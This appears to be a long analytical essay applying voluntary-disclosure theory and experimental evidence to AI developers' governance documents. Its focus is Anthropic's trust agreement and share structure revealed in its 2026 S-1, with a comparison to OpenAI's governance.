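Silent senders had an average number of 1.25, but receivers guessed 1.65 on average. One group of receivers guessed about 1, which was close to the truth, and another guessed 2.5, the middle of the scale, as if silence gave no information about the number. Given the average guess, a sender with a 1 did better by staying silent and a sender with a 2 did better by showing it.

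Some senders also mistakenly withheld a 5, the best possible number. Among senders with a 5, 29 percent did this in the first five rounds and 7 percent in later rounds. These mistakes gave receivers some reason to guess higher early on, but the average of 1.25 already includes them, and receivers still guessed too high.

Players saw the true number after every round, and receivers became more skeptical as the game went on. Jin and colleagues likewise found that receivers were not skeptical enough without repeated feedback. Deversi and colleagues report that full unraveling occurred after enough repetition in experiments published between 1989 and 2003. Those experiments had several receivers and used auctions, which may explain some of the result.

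Outsiders get very little feedback of this kind about governance documents. Anthropic's trust agreement stayed private for about three years and then became public once. Someone who had misjudged it could learn from that, but there are few other developers to apply the lesson to. The receivers in Munich also had an easier task, because they knew the scale and exactly which piece of information the sender was withholding.

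### How much a few naive readers matter

Deversi and colleagues based their predictions on a model by Jeanne Hagenbach and Frédéric Koessler, in which some receivers assume a silent sender is average and the rest reason correctly. The same assumption can be applied to the earlier example, in which a developer's strength is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100.

Let *n* be the share of naive readers. They value every silent developer at 50, and other readers value it at *x*/2, where *x* is the disclosure threshold. If publishing is free, a developer at the threshold is valued at *x* whether or not it discloses, so *x* = 50*n* + (1 − *n*)*x*/2. This gives *x* = 100*n*/(1 + *n*). The last column of the table adds a publishing cost of 10.

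| Share of naive readers | Threshold if publishing is free | Threshold if publishing costs 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 20 |
| 10% | 9 | 27 |
| 25% | 20 | 36 |
| 50% | 33 | 47 |
| All | 50 | 60 |

If a quarter of readers are naive, a fifth of developers stay silent, the same share as if every reader were skeptical and publishing cost 10. With the publishing cost, readers value a silent developer at 10, the true average of the silent group. Naive readers raise that value to 20, so weak developers gain and readers' estimates are less accurate.

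Even if every reader naively assumed that silent developers had average arrangements, the half of developers with above-average arrangements would still publish them. A developer that keeps strong arrangements private must have a reason other than readers' naivety.

### Ranges and long sums

The other 80 participants in Munich could send any range that contained their number. A sender with a 2 could write "between 2 and 5", which is true and sounds better than "2". A skeptical receiver should conclude that the number is 2, just as Grossman's buyers assume that the box holds only six apples. A naive receiver takes the middle of the range and guesses 3.5.

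Most senders understood this very well. Senders chose to send a message 75 percent of the time, and for nearly every true number the most common message was the range from that number up to 5, as the model predicts. Only senders with a 1 more often stayed silent. Receivers again split into a skeptical group and a naive one. On average, they guessed a quarter of the way up the range in the message, or a quarter of the way up the whole scale when the sender stayed silent, while the true number was only about an eighth of the way up.

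Deversi and colleagues tested whether receivers do better when senders must give an exact number or stay silent than when they may give a range. Naive receivers made smaller mistakes under the exact rule. Skeptical receivers did slightly worse because silence told them less than the bottom of a range would have, although the difference could have been due to chance. Across all receivers, the exact rule reduced mistakes, but the effect was statistically significant only when the researchers limited the analysis to senders who had played sensibly. Much of the difference between the two results came from 12 cases in which a sender with a 5 stayed silent, 11 of them under the exact rule.

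Naive readers would also make the phrase "at least two-thirds" more useful to a developer whose real threshold is 67 percent. They might guess a number near the middle of the possible range, around 83 percent, instead of assuming 67. If half of the readers are naive and the rest assume 67, the average estimate is about 75 percent, eight points above the real threshold, even though the developer has written nothing false.

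Stating the exact figure next to the phrase would prevent this. Stiftung Warentest, the main German tester of consumer products, already requires companies that advertise its verdict "very good" to give the precise mark as well.

Length can mislead readers as well. Deversi and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which senders had to disclose their number but could present it as a sum of many smaller ones. Senders with low numbers took advantage of this, and some receivers got the answer wrong because they overestimated their ability to handle complicated messages. A published trust agreement could similarly mislead lay readers, who may find the clause on the trustees' powers but miss the definition 20 pages later that limits those powers.

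### Accuracy labels on AI systems

A summary of a trust can be accurate and still leave out what matters most. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied how people use information like this, but about the quality of AI products rather than of companies.

The researchers recruited 330 people online, who each made 30 decisions about whether a photograph showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones, the "lemons", only 15 percent. The researchers expected people to get about 55 percent right on their own. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group, and participants did not know how many.

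Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons. A group of 30, who faced nine lemons, also saw a data quality score, which let them identify the good system with certainty.

The accuracy score alone did not change how often people delegated, but it helped them choose better systems. With three lemons, it added about 1.2 correct answers out of ten, and with six lemons about 0.8. With nine lemons, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

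The value of a high score depended on the number of lemons. With three lemons, eight systems had high scores and seven of them were good. With nine lemons, four systems had high scores and only one was good. Delegating to one of those four at random would give the right answer about a third of the time, so participants should not have delegated at all. With the no-information and accuracy-score conditions combined, participants facing nine lemons still delegated a third of their decisions. They tended to overestimate the number of lemons when there were few and underestimate it when there were many, and their estimates barely improved.

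Sellers in this experiment could not choose whether to disclose, and every system in a group came with the same kind of information, so participants could not learn anything from one system's silence. The experiment therefore does not test the skeptical inference. It is relevant to premise 3, though, which holds that a disclosure is complete. The results suggest that people use a true but partial label sensibly but misjudge how far to trust it.

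"Has an independent trust" is a label like the accuracy score. Every developer with a strong trust can use it, and so can some with weak ones. How much it should reassure outsiders depends on how many trusts are weak, which they can't tell without reading the agreements.

With full information, participants could identify the good system but still delegated only 58 percent of their decisions to it, losing roughly a fifth of what they could have earned. This is a warning to developers with strong terms. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control, and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons. Only distrust has an obvious counterpart in governance. If readers do not fully believe that a published trust agreement will hold in practice, publishing it is worth less, and fewer developers will do it.

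### Films that critics did not see

Film studios usually show new films to critics before release but sometimes withhold one, a practice known as a cold opening. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, found that cold openings were associated with 10 to 30 percent higher US box-office revenue among 1,303 widely released films. Their 2013 paper, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, covered 1,414 films released between 2000 and 2009, of which 163 opened cold.

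Critics eventually gave the cold-opened films an average score of 30 out of 100, and none reached 67. If moviegoers had inferred from the missing reviews that these films were bad, withholding them from critics would have brought no extra revenue. When Brown and colleagues compared cold openings with films that were similar in budget, genre and other respects, the estimated gain was even larger, between 35 and 55 percent.

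There is also direct evidence that audiences expected these films to be better than they were. Viewers rated them about half a point lower out of ten on IMDb than comparable films that critics had reviewed in advance, as we would expect if some had bought tickets because they overestimated the film.

Brown and colleagues think that some moviegoers follow the unraveling argument for only a step or two, or not at all. A model built on this assumption could explain the extra revenue, which the standard model could not.

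The study cautions that the link may not be causal. Studios choose which films to withhold, and they might choose bad films with unusually good trailers. If so, heavy marketing should help cold openings in particular, but it was associated with lower revenue for them. Alternatively, many moviegoers may not know that critics have yet to see a film. Premise 5 would still fail, because the audience has to notice silence before it can draw any conclusion, but the remedy would be to point out the omission rather than to explain what omissions usually mean.

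Cold openings also became more common. Studios withheld about 6 percent of films from critics from 2000 to 2005, when the extra revenue from doing so was too small to distinguish from zero. From 2006 to 2009 they withheld about 18 percent, and the extra revenue was about a third on the opening weekend. Brown and colleagues think that studios had at first expected audiences to be more skeptical, then noticed that films did well enough without reviews. Audiences learned more slowly. If an AI developer's vague summary drew little criticism, the developer and its competitors could likewise learn that they do well enough without disclosing more.

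The size of the film effect probably overstates how easily a developer could mislead recruits. A moviegoer risks only the price of a ticket and has little reason to think hard about a missing review, while recruits have far more at stake and can ask questions. But film audiences learn within days how good a film was, whereas a recruit may never find out how strong a trust is unless it comes into conflict with investors.

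### Salad dressings and health plans

Nutrition labels in American supermarkets were voluntary until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made them compulsory for most foods. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, used labels and checkout data to compare salad dressings before and after the change. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label, and most of the fattier ones did not. Unraveling had therefore started with the low-fat dressings, as the theory predicts, but stopped before reaching most of the others.

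According to Mathios, the unlabeled dressings still varied widely in fat content, and the fattiest lost a significant share of their sales once they had to disclose it. This shows that shoppers did not already know how fatty those dressings were, but not that they had been naive. If the cost of labeling had kept a whole group of dressings unlabeled, rational shoppers would have judged each one by the group's average. They would have underestimated the fat in the fattiest dressings, which would have lost sales under the law anyway.

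We could tell the explanations apart by looking at the whole unlabeled group. If shoppers had been right on average, the unlabeled dressings with less fat should have gained sales when the law revealed their fat content. If shoppers had been too trusting, the group as a whole should have lost sales. The cost explanation is strained, though, because Mathios describes labels as credible and cheap. Premise 4 could also matter, since some people don't care about fat and others associate it with flavor.

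For trust agreements, the useful finding in this study is that the silent products varied. When only some developers disclose voluntarily, one with a mediocre trust may look the same from outside as one whose trust investors can dissolve at will, and only the developer with the mediocre trust would gain from revealing the difference.

Health insurers are a harder case for the theory because they prefer some customers to others. In *Competition and disclosure incentives*, Jin (2005) studied whether health maintenance organizations (HMOs), US insurers that provide care through a limited network of doctors, voluntarily published measures of their quality. They disclosed less than unraveling predicts, even after she allowed for cost and demand, and disclosure was lower in highly competitive markets. Jin thinks that plans use disclosure to set themselves apart from their competitors. For example,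 when one plan already competes on quality, another may prefer to compete on something else and not publish its scores.

That result counts against the expectation that competition will lead AI developers to publish their governance documents. A developer that can't match a rival's trust might offer staff higher pay instead, and it would gain nothing by publishing a comparison it would lose.

*Incentives for voluntary disclosure of quality information in HMO markets* (2010) also found that unraveling was important but incomplete, and that plans in markets with many high-risk consumers were less likely to disclose. A good score may attract people who expect to need a lot of care and are expensive to insure. Premise 4 fails here, because a plan may not want everyone to think well of it. The closest parallel among AI developers is a trust that attracts recruits who will object to the developer's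 commercial plans.

Neither study of health plans measures what consumers inferred from a missing score, so both are weak evidence about consumer skepticism. They do show that silence can persist for reasons unrelated to skepticism.

Organizations that disclose can also stop, starting with the weakest. KFF Health News reported in *HMOs with Low Ratings More Likely Than Higher-Rated HMOs To Keep Scores Secret* that researchers found plans with low scores were more likely to withdraw from public reporting. David Himmelstein, a co-author of the study, pointed out that average published scores could then rise even if care did not improve. If all five developers in the earlier example published one year and the two weakest stopped the next, the average published strength would rise from 60 to 80 even if no developer changed its governance. A comparison of AI developers based only on published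 documents would have the same problem.

### Business schools and their rankings

Applicants can look up a business school's ranking in a magazine, so leaving it off the school's website does little to hide it. For *Strategic Disclosure* (2015), Luca and Smith checked in spring 2012 whether the main web pages of 240 US business schools mentioned any ranking, and compared the results with each school's U.S. News ranking.

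| U.S. News rank | Schools that mentioned any ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 1–10 | 9% |
| 11–25 | 40% |
| 26–50 | 88% |
| 51–75 | 76% |
| 76–116 | 67% |
| Unranked | 66% |

Below rank 25 the pattern is roughly what unraveling predicts, but the best schools were the least likely to mention their rankings. Bond and Zeng attributed this to caution about what the audience wants. Luca and Smith prefer "countersignaling", an idea from a 2002 paper by Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, in which a middling school needs its ranking to distinguish itself from weak ones, while a top school can show confidence by leaving its ranking out. Schools that appeared more often in the *New York Times* were also less likely to mention a ranking, which fits the idea that fame makes disclosure less useful.

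Applicants who see no ranking on a famous school's website are reasoning correctly when they don't think worse of the school. The five-developer example assumed that outsiders knew only what each developer published, but these applicants know much more about the school than what its website shows.

A developer with a strong reputation for safety might feel that it doesn't need to prove itself either, but outsiders can't learn a voting threshold from its reputation. Applicants can check a school's ranking elsewhere, whereas outsiders had no other way to look up the override terms of Anthropic's trust while the agreement was private.

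Of the schools that did mention rankings, 72 percent obscured some detail, for example by writing "top 20" when they were 20th, omitting that a ranking covered only one region, or quoting an old ranking without the current one. Schools were also selective about which credentials they mentioned. Princeton Review publishes an unordered list of good business schools. None of the top 50 schools mentioned being on it, but 30 percent of the unranked schools did. Unranked schools were also the most likely to advertise an accreditation that almost every school in the sample had.

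These habits are probably the best guide to how a developer would describe its governance. Public benefit corporation status resembles the accreditation because many companies can have it and it does not rank them. Developers with little else to show have the most reason to emphasize it.

More recent work suggests that such emphasis may not persuade people. *In The Rankings Game, B-Schools Can 'Lose by Gaining'* (Ethier, 2026) reports on a study by Chris Moos of 64 business schools worldwide between 2014 and 2018. Moos measured interest in a program by the number of applicants who paid to send it their admissions test scores, then looked at which combinations of rankings and accreditations went with high interest. Programs missing from as many as three rankings could still attract a lot of interest if they did well elsewhere. Programs that relied on accreditation alone, or only on their university's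 overall ranking, attracted less.

Moos takes this as evidence that staying out of a ranking can be harmless. I would be careful about equating absence with silence, however, because applicants understood why some schools were missing. One of his examples is University College Dublin, which is absent from the U.S. News ranking because that ranking covers American programs. The accreditation result is more relevant to AI developers. If applicants react coolly to a school that shows only its accreditation, recruits may do the same when a developer discloses only its legal form.

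### Readers who do this for a living

Most of these studies involve ordinary consumers. Lawyers, analysts and specialist journalists read governance documents closely, but there is less evidence about professional readers like them. IR Impact's *IR papers* (2023) describes an analysis of the prepared remarks in more than 60,000 US earnings calls, in which managers discuss quarterly results with investors. Managers with disappointing results often make hopeful but vague statements about the future. Investors reacted more negatively to calls with many such statements, but they saw through them only gradually.

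The correlation doesn't prove that investors marked companies down for being vague, because managers use this language when results are bad, and some of the reaction may have been to the results. The study also concerns vague wording rather than silence. The best evidence on how professionals react to silence is still the small markdown that Bertomeu and colleagues estimated for companies that gave no earnings forecast. That markdown doesn't necessarily mean investors were too trusting, since the same estimates imply that they could learn little about a company's earnings from its silence.

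The effect of professional readers on a developer depends on how much it also cares about lay readers. Suppose a developer gives the two groups equal weight, and all the professional readers are skeptical but half the lay readers are naive, as in Munich. A quarter of the opinion it cares about is then naive. By the earlier table, it stays silent at strengths below 20 when publishing is free and below 36 when publishing costs 10. A developer that cares only about professional readers would publish at strengths above 0 in the first case and above 20 in the second.

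Experts can also make lay readers less naive by sharing their findings. Films offer some evidence of this. The extra revenue from cold openings was smaller in Mexico, where films often came out after American reviews had appeared. People who could read those reviews did not need to reason about missing ones.

But critics write about films they have seen, and a lawyer can comment in detail only on an agreement that somebody has released. While a document is private, an expert has to notice that something is missing and persuade others that it matters. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, which describes a laboratory experiment on firms with several facts to reveal, gives the example of a company that sells in Boston and New York but reports its results only for New York. Only investors who know about the Boston business can notice the omission. People who know which clauses trust agreements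 normally contain are the most likely to notice a missing one, and there are few of them outside the firms that draft these agreements.

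## Anthropic's trust agreement, 2023 to 2026

For about three years, Anthropic described its trust agreement but did not release it, so lawyers could not comment on it in detail. Stein-Perlman inferred from the missing details that the trust might be powerless. The text became public on 26 October 2026 as an exhibit to the company's S-1. Outsiders can now compare that inference with the terms, much as Brown and colleagues compared films that studios had withheld from critics with the reviews those films later received.

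The theory applies fairly well to this case because outsiders knew that the agreement existed, a court could enforce it, and stating one voting threshold would have been a small burden. Under the theory, a company with strong terms that wanted outsiders to know they were strong would have published them early. Either the terms were weaker than the announcements suggested, or one of the theory's premises did not hold.

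### Two summaries in 2023

When Anthropic introduced the trust in September 2023, it said it wanted directors to be accountable at "key junctures", when its decisions would have consequences far beyond the company. It had created Class T stock, which only the trust holds, when it closed a funding round.

Morley and colleagues published their summary on 28 October, describing the arrangement as an attempt to "fine-tune the levers of corporate governance". Trustees would gain the power to elect a majority of directors over time, and they had to use their powers to ensure that the company pursued both profit and its mission. On this description, the trustees' job was not to put safety ahead of everything else.

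Neither summary gave the size of the stockholder majority needed to overrule the trustees. Outsiders could infer little from that omission in 2023. The trust was new and did not yet elect most of the board, so they could believe the company was still working out the details.

### Criticism and the certificate, 2024 to mid-2026

That excuse was weaker by May 2024, when Stein-Perlman published his criticism. Anthropic did not respond by publishing the agreement. Outsiders learned more from the company's certificate of incorporation, which AI Lab Watch obtained and analyzed later that year. Besides setting a threshold for stockholders, the certificate required 75 percent of the board to approve changes to the trust's terms, so two dissenting directors on a board of five or seven could block them. A trust that elected a majority of the board would therefore have an effective veto over those changes.

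That veto covered changes to the certificate, but not necessarily changes to the trust agreement. The company's lawyers had written that the same rules for important amendments applied to both documents. If the lawyers were right, anyone who bought a copy of the certificate in 2024 could read the threshold that the company had left out of its announcement. The main things they still could not learn were who held the shares and whether the stockholders' right to enforce the trust gave stockholders another way to disempower the trustees.

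This makes Anthropic's silence after 2024 harder to interpret than its earlier silence. A company gains little by hiding a number that is already available, so Anthropic's continued reluctance looks more like a general habit than an attempt to conceal one bad term. But publishing the agreement would also have had fewer downsides than before, and it would have shown whether there was a second route.

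Outsiders kept using the certificates for years. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a study of how AI companies' legal structures relate to their missions, takes the wording of Anthropic's public benefit from copies of them in a shared online folder.

By 2026, legal scholars took the stockholders' override for granted, and some approved of it. Fried (2026), a Harvard law professor writing with a doctoral student, analyzed the risk of giving independent guardians power over a company, as when the independent board of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's fought with the company's owner, Unilever. Fried and the student suggest that this risk can explain why Anthropic adopted a "kill switch" that lets a supermajority of investors get rid of the trust. According to Fortune, they consider Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, though not because it resolves the tension between mission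 and profit.

Stein-Perlman had seen the same power as a possible weakness. Readers disagree about whether an override is good, so they would not all treat silence about it as bad news, and premise 4 was at best partly true. But this disagreement does not excuse the missing percentage, because investors who like the override would want to know how easily they could use it.

### New terms before the filing

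In the weeks before the S-1, Anthropic changed the arrangements that outsiders were asking about. On 17 September it merged the trust's 1,000 shares of Class T stock into one, without affecting the trust's powers. A week later, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), the company was planning a special share for the founders and a class of employee stock that would break ties on some corporate issues.

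loops, writing on 7 October, expected Anthropic to amend its certificate again just before the listing. The post urged the company to publish the trust and voting agreements at once, but allowed that waiting a month or two for the listing was "not that bad".

The trust's power in practice could differ from its power on paper. The trust could elect four of seven directors, but one of its seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three by stockholders. The chief executive could normally break a tie, so for at least four months the trust's directors could not outvote the others. Outsiders could learn this from the certificate and the list of directors, without seeing the trust agreement. The trust could have filled the seat, so the trustees were at least partly responsible for the gap.

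*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that, according to the S-1, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees influence decisions mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. The certificate also requires the company to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which gives the trustees time to act through the board. On 22 October, the Wall Street Journal story in Bilanz called the trust opaque and reported that it could block important decisions, which overstated its power if readers took it to mean a direct veto.

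### What each class of stock does

The Anthropic filing describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holder | Vote | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other stockholders | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total while Class F exists | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
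| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which also elects the directors whom the trust does not choose | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with no general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote and the trust's vote are separate, and between them they elect the whole board. The founders cannot use their 50.1 percent to fill the trust's seats, and the trust has no say in ordinary stockholder proposals.

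Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. The founders' shares together make up about 10 percent of the company. Amazon, Google and a charitable fund that Anthropic set up hold roughly a third of the stock, but their shares have no votes, so the founders have about 15 percent of the Class A votes. This raises their share of the general vote from 50.1 percent to around 57 percent. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of this equity. Afterwards, the founders would together own about 2 percent of the company and still have almost 52 percent of the vote.

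Ordinary stockholders have real power only when the founders are divided. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, their special share is voted in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A stockholders favor a proposal by 60 to 40, the founders' share adds about 30 points in favor and 20 against, so the result is still 60 to 40.

The special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date. According to the Reuters report on KSL, the board will then divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. So a buyer with most of the votes would need several elections to replace the stockholders' directors, and even then would not control the trust's seats.

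Amazon and Google could matter more once the founders' share no longer exists, because sales of their Class N shares could then change who wins a general vote. Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. While the founders' share exists, such sales only divide the remaining 49.9 percent of the vote among more people.

### Who can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them, without needing the support of outside investors. This fits the September report that employee stock would break ties on some issues, and Popular AI's account of Class E as a vote on specified protections.

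Neither his list of takeaways nor the Reuters report gives the vote that the founders and employees need for an override. To learn how hard the override is to use, a reader has to check the trust agreement, which is Exhibit 99.1 to the S-1. The founders' agreement, Exhibit 99.2, is relevant too, because a rule about how the founders vote among themselves could make an override harder or easier.

The most likely test of the trust would be a dispute between its directors and the chief executive. At OpenAI in November 2023, employees sided with the chief executive against the board. If Anthropic's staff did the same, the founders would have the allies they need, and the trustees would know this before they acted. But employees might side against the founders if they thought the founders were abandoning the mission, which is probably why many of them joined. In that case Class E would protect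 the trust.

The S-1 also covers the possibility that the trust loses its share. According to Reuters, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions even if Class T passed to someone with no commitment to the mission. This is a much weaker safeguard than having the trustees choose the board, because only stockholders can sue to enforce those provisions.

In the filing, Anthropic explained the design by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and saying that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The 2023 post gave a different reason for the trust, that directors who answer only to stockholders have too little incentive to consider everyone else. These reasons are compatible if the founders care more about the mission than investors do. But none of them explains why outsiders could not read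 the agreement until 2026, and the company declined to comment to Reuters.

### Were the terms as weak as silence suggested?

Stein-Perlman's basic suspicion was right, because other people can overrule the trustees. He also suggested that the threat of being overruled might deter them, and this still applies, though the threat now comes from the founders and employees. A skeptic can add that Anthropic gave its founders a majority of the general vote shortly before it had to publish the rules, and that the trust has no role in running the company.

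Mowshowitz thought the trust still looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The S-1 lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trustees should have, but Lichtenberg describes the four trustees in office as coming from global health, national security, central banking and physics. A trust with strong legal powers might still use them cautiously.

Stein-Perlman's more specific worry, that a few large investors might easily override the trust, looks wrong for Anthropic as it listed in November. Amazon and Google have no general vote. The trust elects and removes most of the board, its share does not expire, and Mowshowitz expects it to run the company once enough founders leave. Before the listing, converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock.

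Whether outsiders were right to infer from Anthropic's silence that the trust was weak therefore depends on whom they wanted it to restrain. The trust is strong against outside investors and much weaker against founders who have their employees' support. The five-developer example put strength on a single scale, but a company can be near the top for one purpose and well below it for another. Most of the discussion in 2024 was about investors, and on that question the silence made the trust look weaker than it turned out to be. The skeptical inference was closer to the truth about the trust's power over management.

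On a single scale, I would put the terms somewhere in the middle. That fits complete unraveling less well than a model in which publishing has moderate drawbacks, so some developers with fairly respectable terms stay silent. Grossman's buyers would probably have been too pessimistic about investors' power. They may also have been too pessimistic about the size of the majority, depending on the threshold in 2024, when outsiders were trying to guess it.

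The theory's other prediction, that silence would not last, did worse. Anthropic stayed silent for two and a half years after a public challenge and disclosed its agreements only when it had to file them with the SEC.

One possible reason for the delay is that a strong trust might scare investors, and the stock market's reaction bears on this. Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, 34 percent above the offer price of $83 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). At that price the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. Buyers could read the governance terms, including a warning that Class A holders would generally not be able to affect the outcome of any vote.

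The terms did not prevent a very successful sale, although investors might have paid more for a company with an ordinary structure. Investors had also seen similar restrictions elsewhere: according to figures that Lichtenberg cites, 41 percent of US companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. A trust that elects most of the board is much less common, but the sale's success still makes it harder to believe that publishing the agreement in 2024 would have driven investors away.

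### How much one case can tell us

The largest problem with this test is that Anthropic may have rewritten the agreement before filing it. The founders' share and the employee stock were new, and the override that Mowshowitz describes involves both founders and employees. In May 2026, Fried still described a switch held by investors. The filed terms may therefore differ from the ones that the company kept private in 2024.

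The changes could bias the test in either direction. A company that knows it must publish an agreement has a reason to improve it first, in which case the earlier, undisclosed version was worse. It may also want to give the founders more protection before selling shares to the public, in which case the earlier trust may have been more independent of them. Comparing the 2023 text with the filed one would settle this.

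A filing also need not include agreements that have ended. loops wanted to see the voting agreement because it might have obliged the trust to choose particular directors. Rijo's inventory of exhibits includes a stockholders' agreement but nothing called a voting agreement. The stockholders' agreement may have replaced the voting agreement. If so, outsiders can find out how the trust works now without learning whether it was free to choose directors in 2024. The founders' agreement concerns a company that the founders organized for the listing, so its absence before October is not evidence that anyone was hiding it.

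Some of the information was already public. Outsiders had read one amendment threshold in the certificate, and the company had announced that an override existed. But outsiders had no account of how the documents related to each other.

Even a clear result would have been limited evidence, because it concerns a single company. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that 90 percent of silent developers have weak terms or that silence is uninformative and only half do. Finding that one silent developer has weak terms would raise the probability of the first view from 50 to 64 percent, and finding that its terms are strong would lower it to 17 percent. Anthropic's mixed terms fall between these cases, so they should not change anyone's view much.

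The text of an agreement also cannot show how people will behave under it. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted by the Associated Press, expects the real test to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) says the company will probably ask investors for patience during its first years on the market while it spends billions. Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, asked the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Outsiders will have better evidence about the trust after such a conflict than any exhibit can provide.

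### The Public Benefit Report

Anthropic published its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) in October 2026, with far more control over the contents than it had over the S-1. Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders at least every two years, but does not generally require it to publish the report. The report is therefore a better guide than the S-1 to what the company wants outsiders to know.

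The company assesses its progress under five headings, which it calls pillars:

- solving the technical problems of AI safety;
- making safety a universal practice backed by law;
- strengthening democracy and global stability;
- expanding prosperity;
- sharing the benefits of AI with everyone.

In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, writes that the company has made significant progress but that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Her examples, which outsiders could in principle check, include security teams using Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and the World Health Organization's Africa office cutting the time an Ebola situation report takes from as much as a day to less than an hour.

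The contents page lists no chapter on the trust's terms, such as how trustees get their seats or who can overrule them, though readers can find out how Claude helped to analyze clinic records in Burkina Faso. The trustees' closing commentary runs about two pages, after 12 pages of the company's own assessment. Its inclusion shows that the company was willing to let the trustees address the public, but readers can't judge how independent the commentary is without knowing who has power over the trustees.

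This looks like the sanitization in Shin's model, in which a manager reports the successes and leaves out the rest. An innocent explanation is that a public benefit report naturally focuses on results, and the S-1 made the governance documents available in the same month. After 26 October, anyone could read them in the exhibits. Still, many more people will read a short illustrated report than a trust agreement, and one more page could have covered who elects the directors and what it takes to overrule the trustees.

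The choice of pillars also makes the report hard to use as a check on the company. Whether democracies keep their lead in AI depends mostly on governments and other developers, so that pillar could succeed or fail however well Anthropic performs. Amodei acknowledges that the company controls only some of these outcomes. According to the Associated Press story, experts think the mechanisms Anthropic describes leave it wide discretion over how to measure its benefit to society. A voting threshold leaves no such discretion, because the number the company states is either correct or incorrect.

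Some of Anthropic's other voluntary commitments are easier to check. The company put 846.8 million Class N shares into its Public Benefit Fund. These made up about 5 percent of the company and were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The transfer is much stronger evidence of intent than a mission statement, because it is expensive and the amount is public. But it does not restrain the company's managers, because Class N shares have no general vote.

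The report could become more informative with time. Anthropic plans to publish it every year and to keep adding to the record on its website. Readers of the second report will be able to see which measures have disappeared since the first, and will know that the company had the figures. Such an omission would justify much more skepticism than a missing chapter that the company never promised to write.

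## OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI compared

Anthropic released its trust agreement because it wanted to list its shares. OpenAI has not listed, but outsiders can read a lot about who controls it, mostly because two state attorneys general negotiated for public commitments. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to companies that listed long ago. xAI amended its charter to give up its benefit corporation status, and more than a year passed before this became news.

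### What OpenAI published before 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and the founding papers it filed with Delaware and with California's registry of charities are public (OpenAI, 2017). In 2018 it published the OpenAI Charter, which no law required. In the Charter's best-known clause, "stop and assist", OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that shares its values if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first.

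The promise would be expensive to keep, but it is hard to check because OpenAI would itself decide which projects share its values and how close they are. Its general statements have also changed often. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company dropped the word "safely" when it restructured.

The more important document was the operating agreement of the for-profit company that OpenAI set up in 2019. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI staff and nonprofit lawyers, this contract put the charitable mission above all else. A cap also limited investors' returns, but the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, says the size of the cap is not transparent. As late as 2025, Encode, an AI policy group, was promoting an open letter that asked OpenAI about both the cap and the agreement.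 The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and nine former OpenAI employees.

A duty to put the mission first is much stronger than what an ordinary company offers, so by the unraveling argument OpenAI should have shown the contract to everyone. Investors may be part of the reason it did not. In May 2025 the company told California's attorney general that many potential investors in its recent funding rounds had stayed away because of its governance structure. OpenAI was defending its plan to change that structure, so it had a reason to stress investors' reluctance. Large investors could also have asked to read the contract privately, in which case they would have learned nothing new from its publication. Still, a company that has trouble raising money because of its governance is unlikely to publicize the details.

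### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation that would run the business by itself, while the nonprofit did charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review. She represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. In May 2025, after months of outside criticism, the company announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

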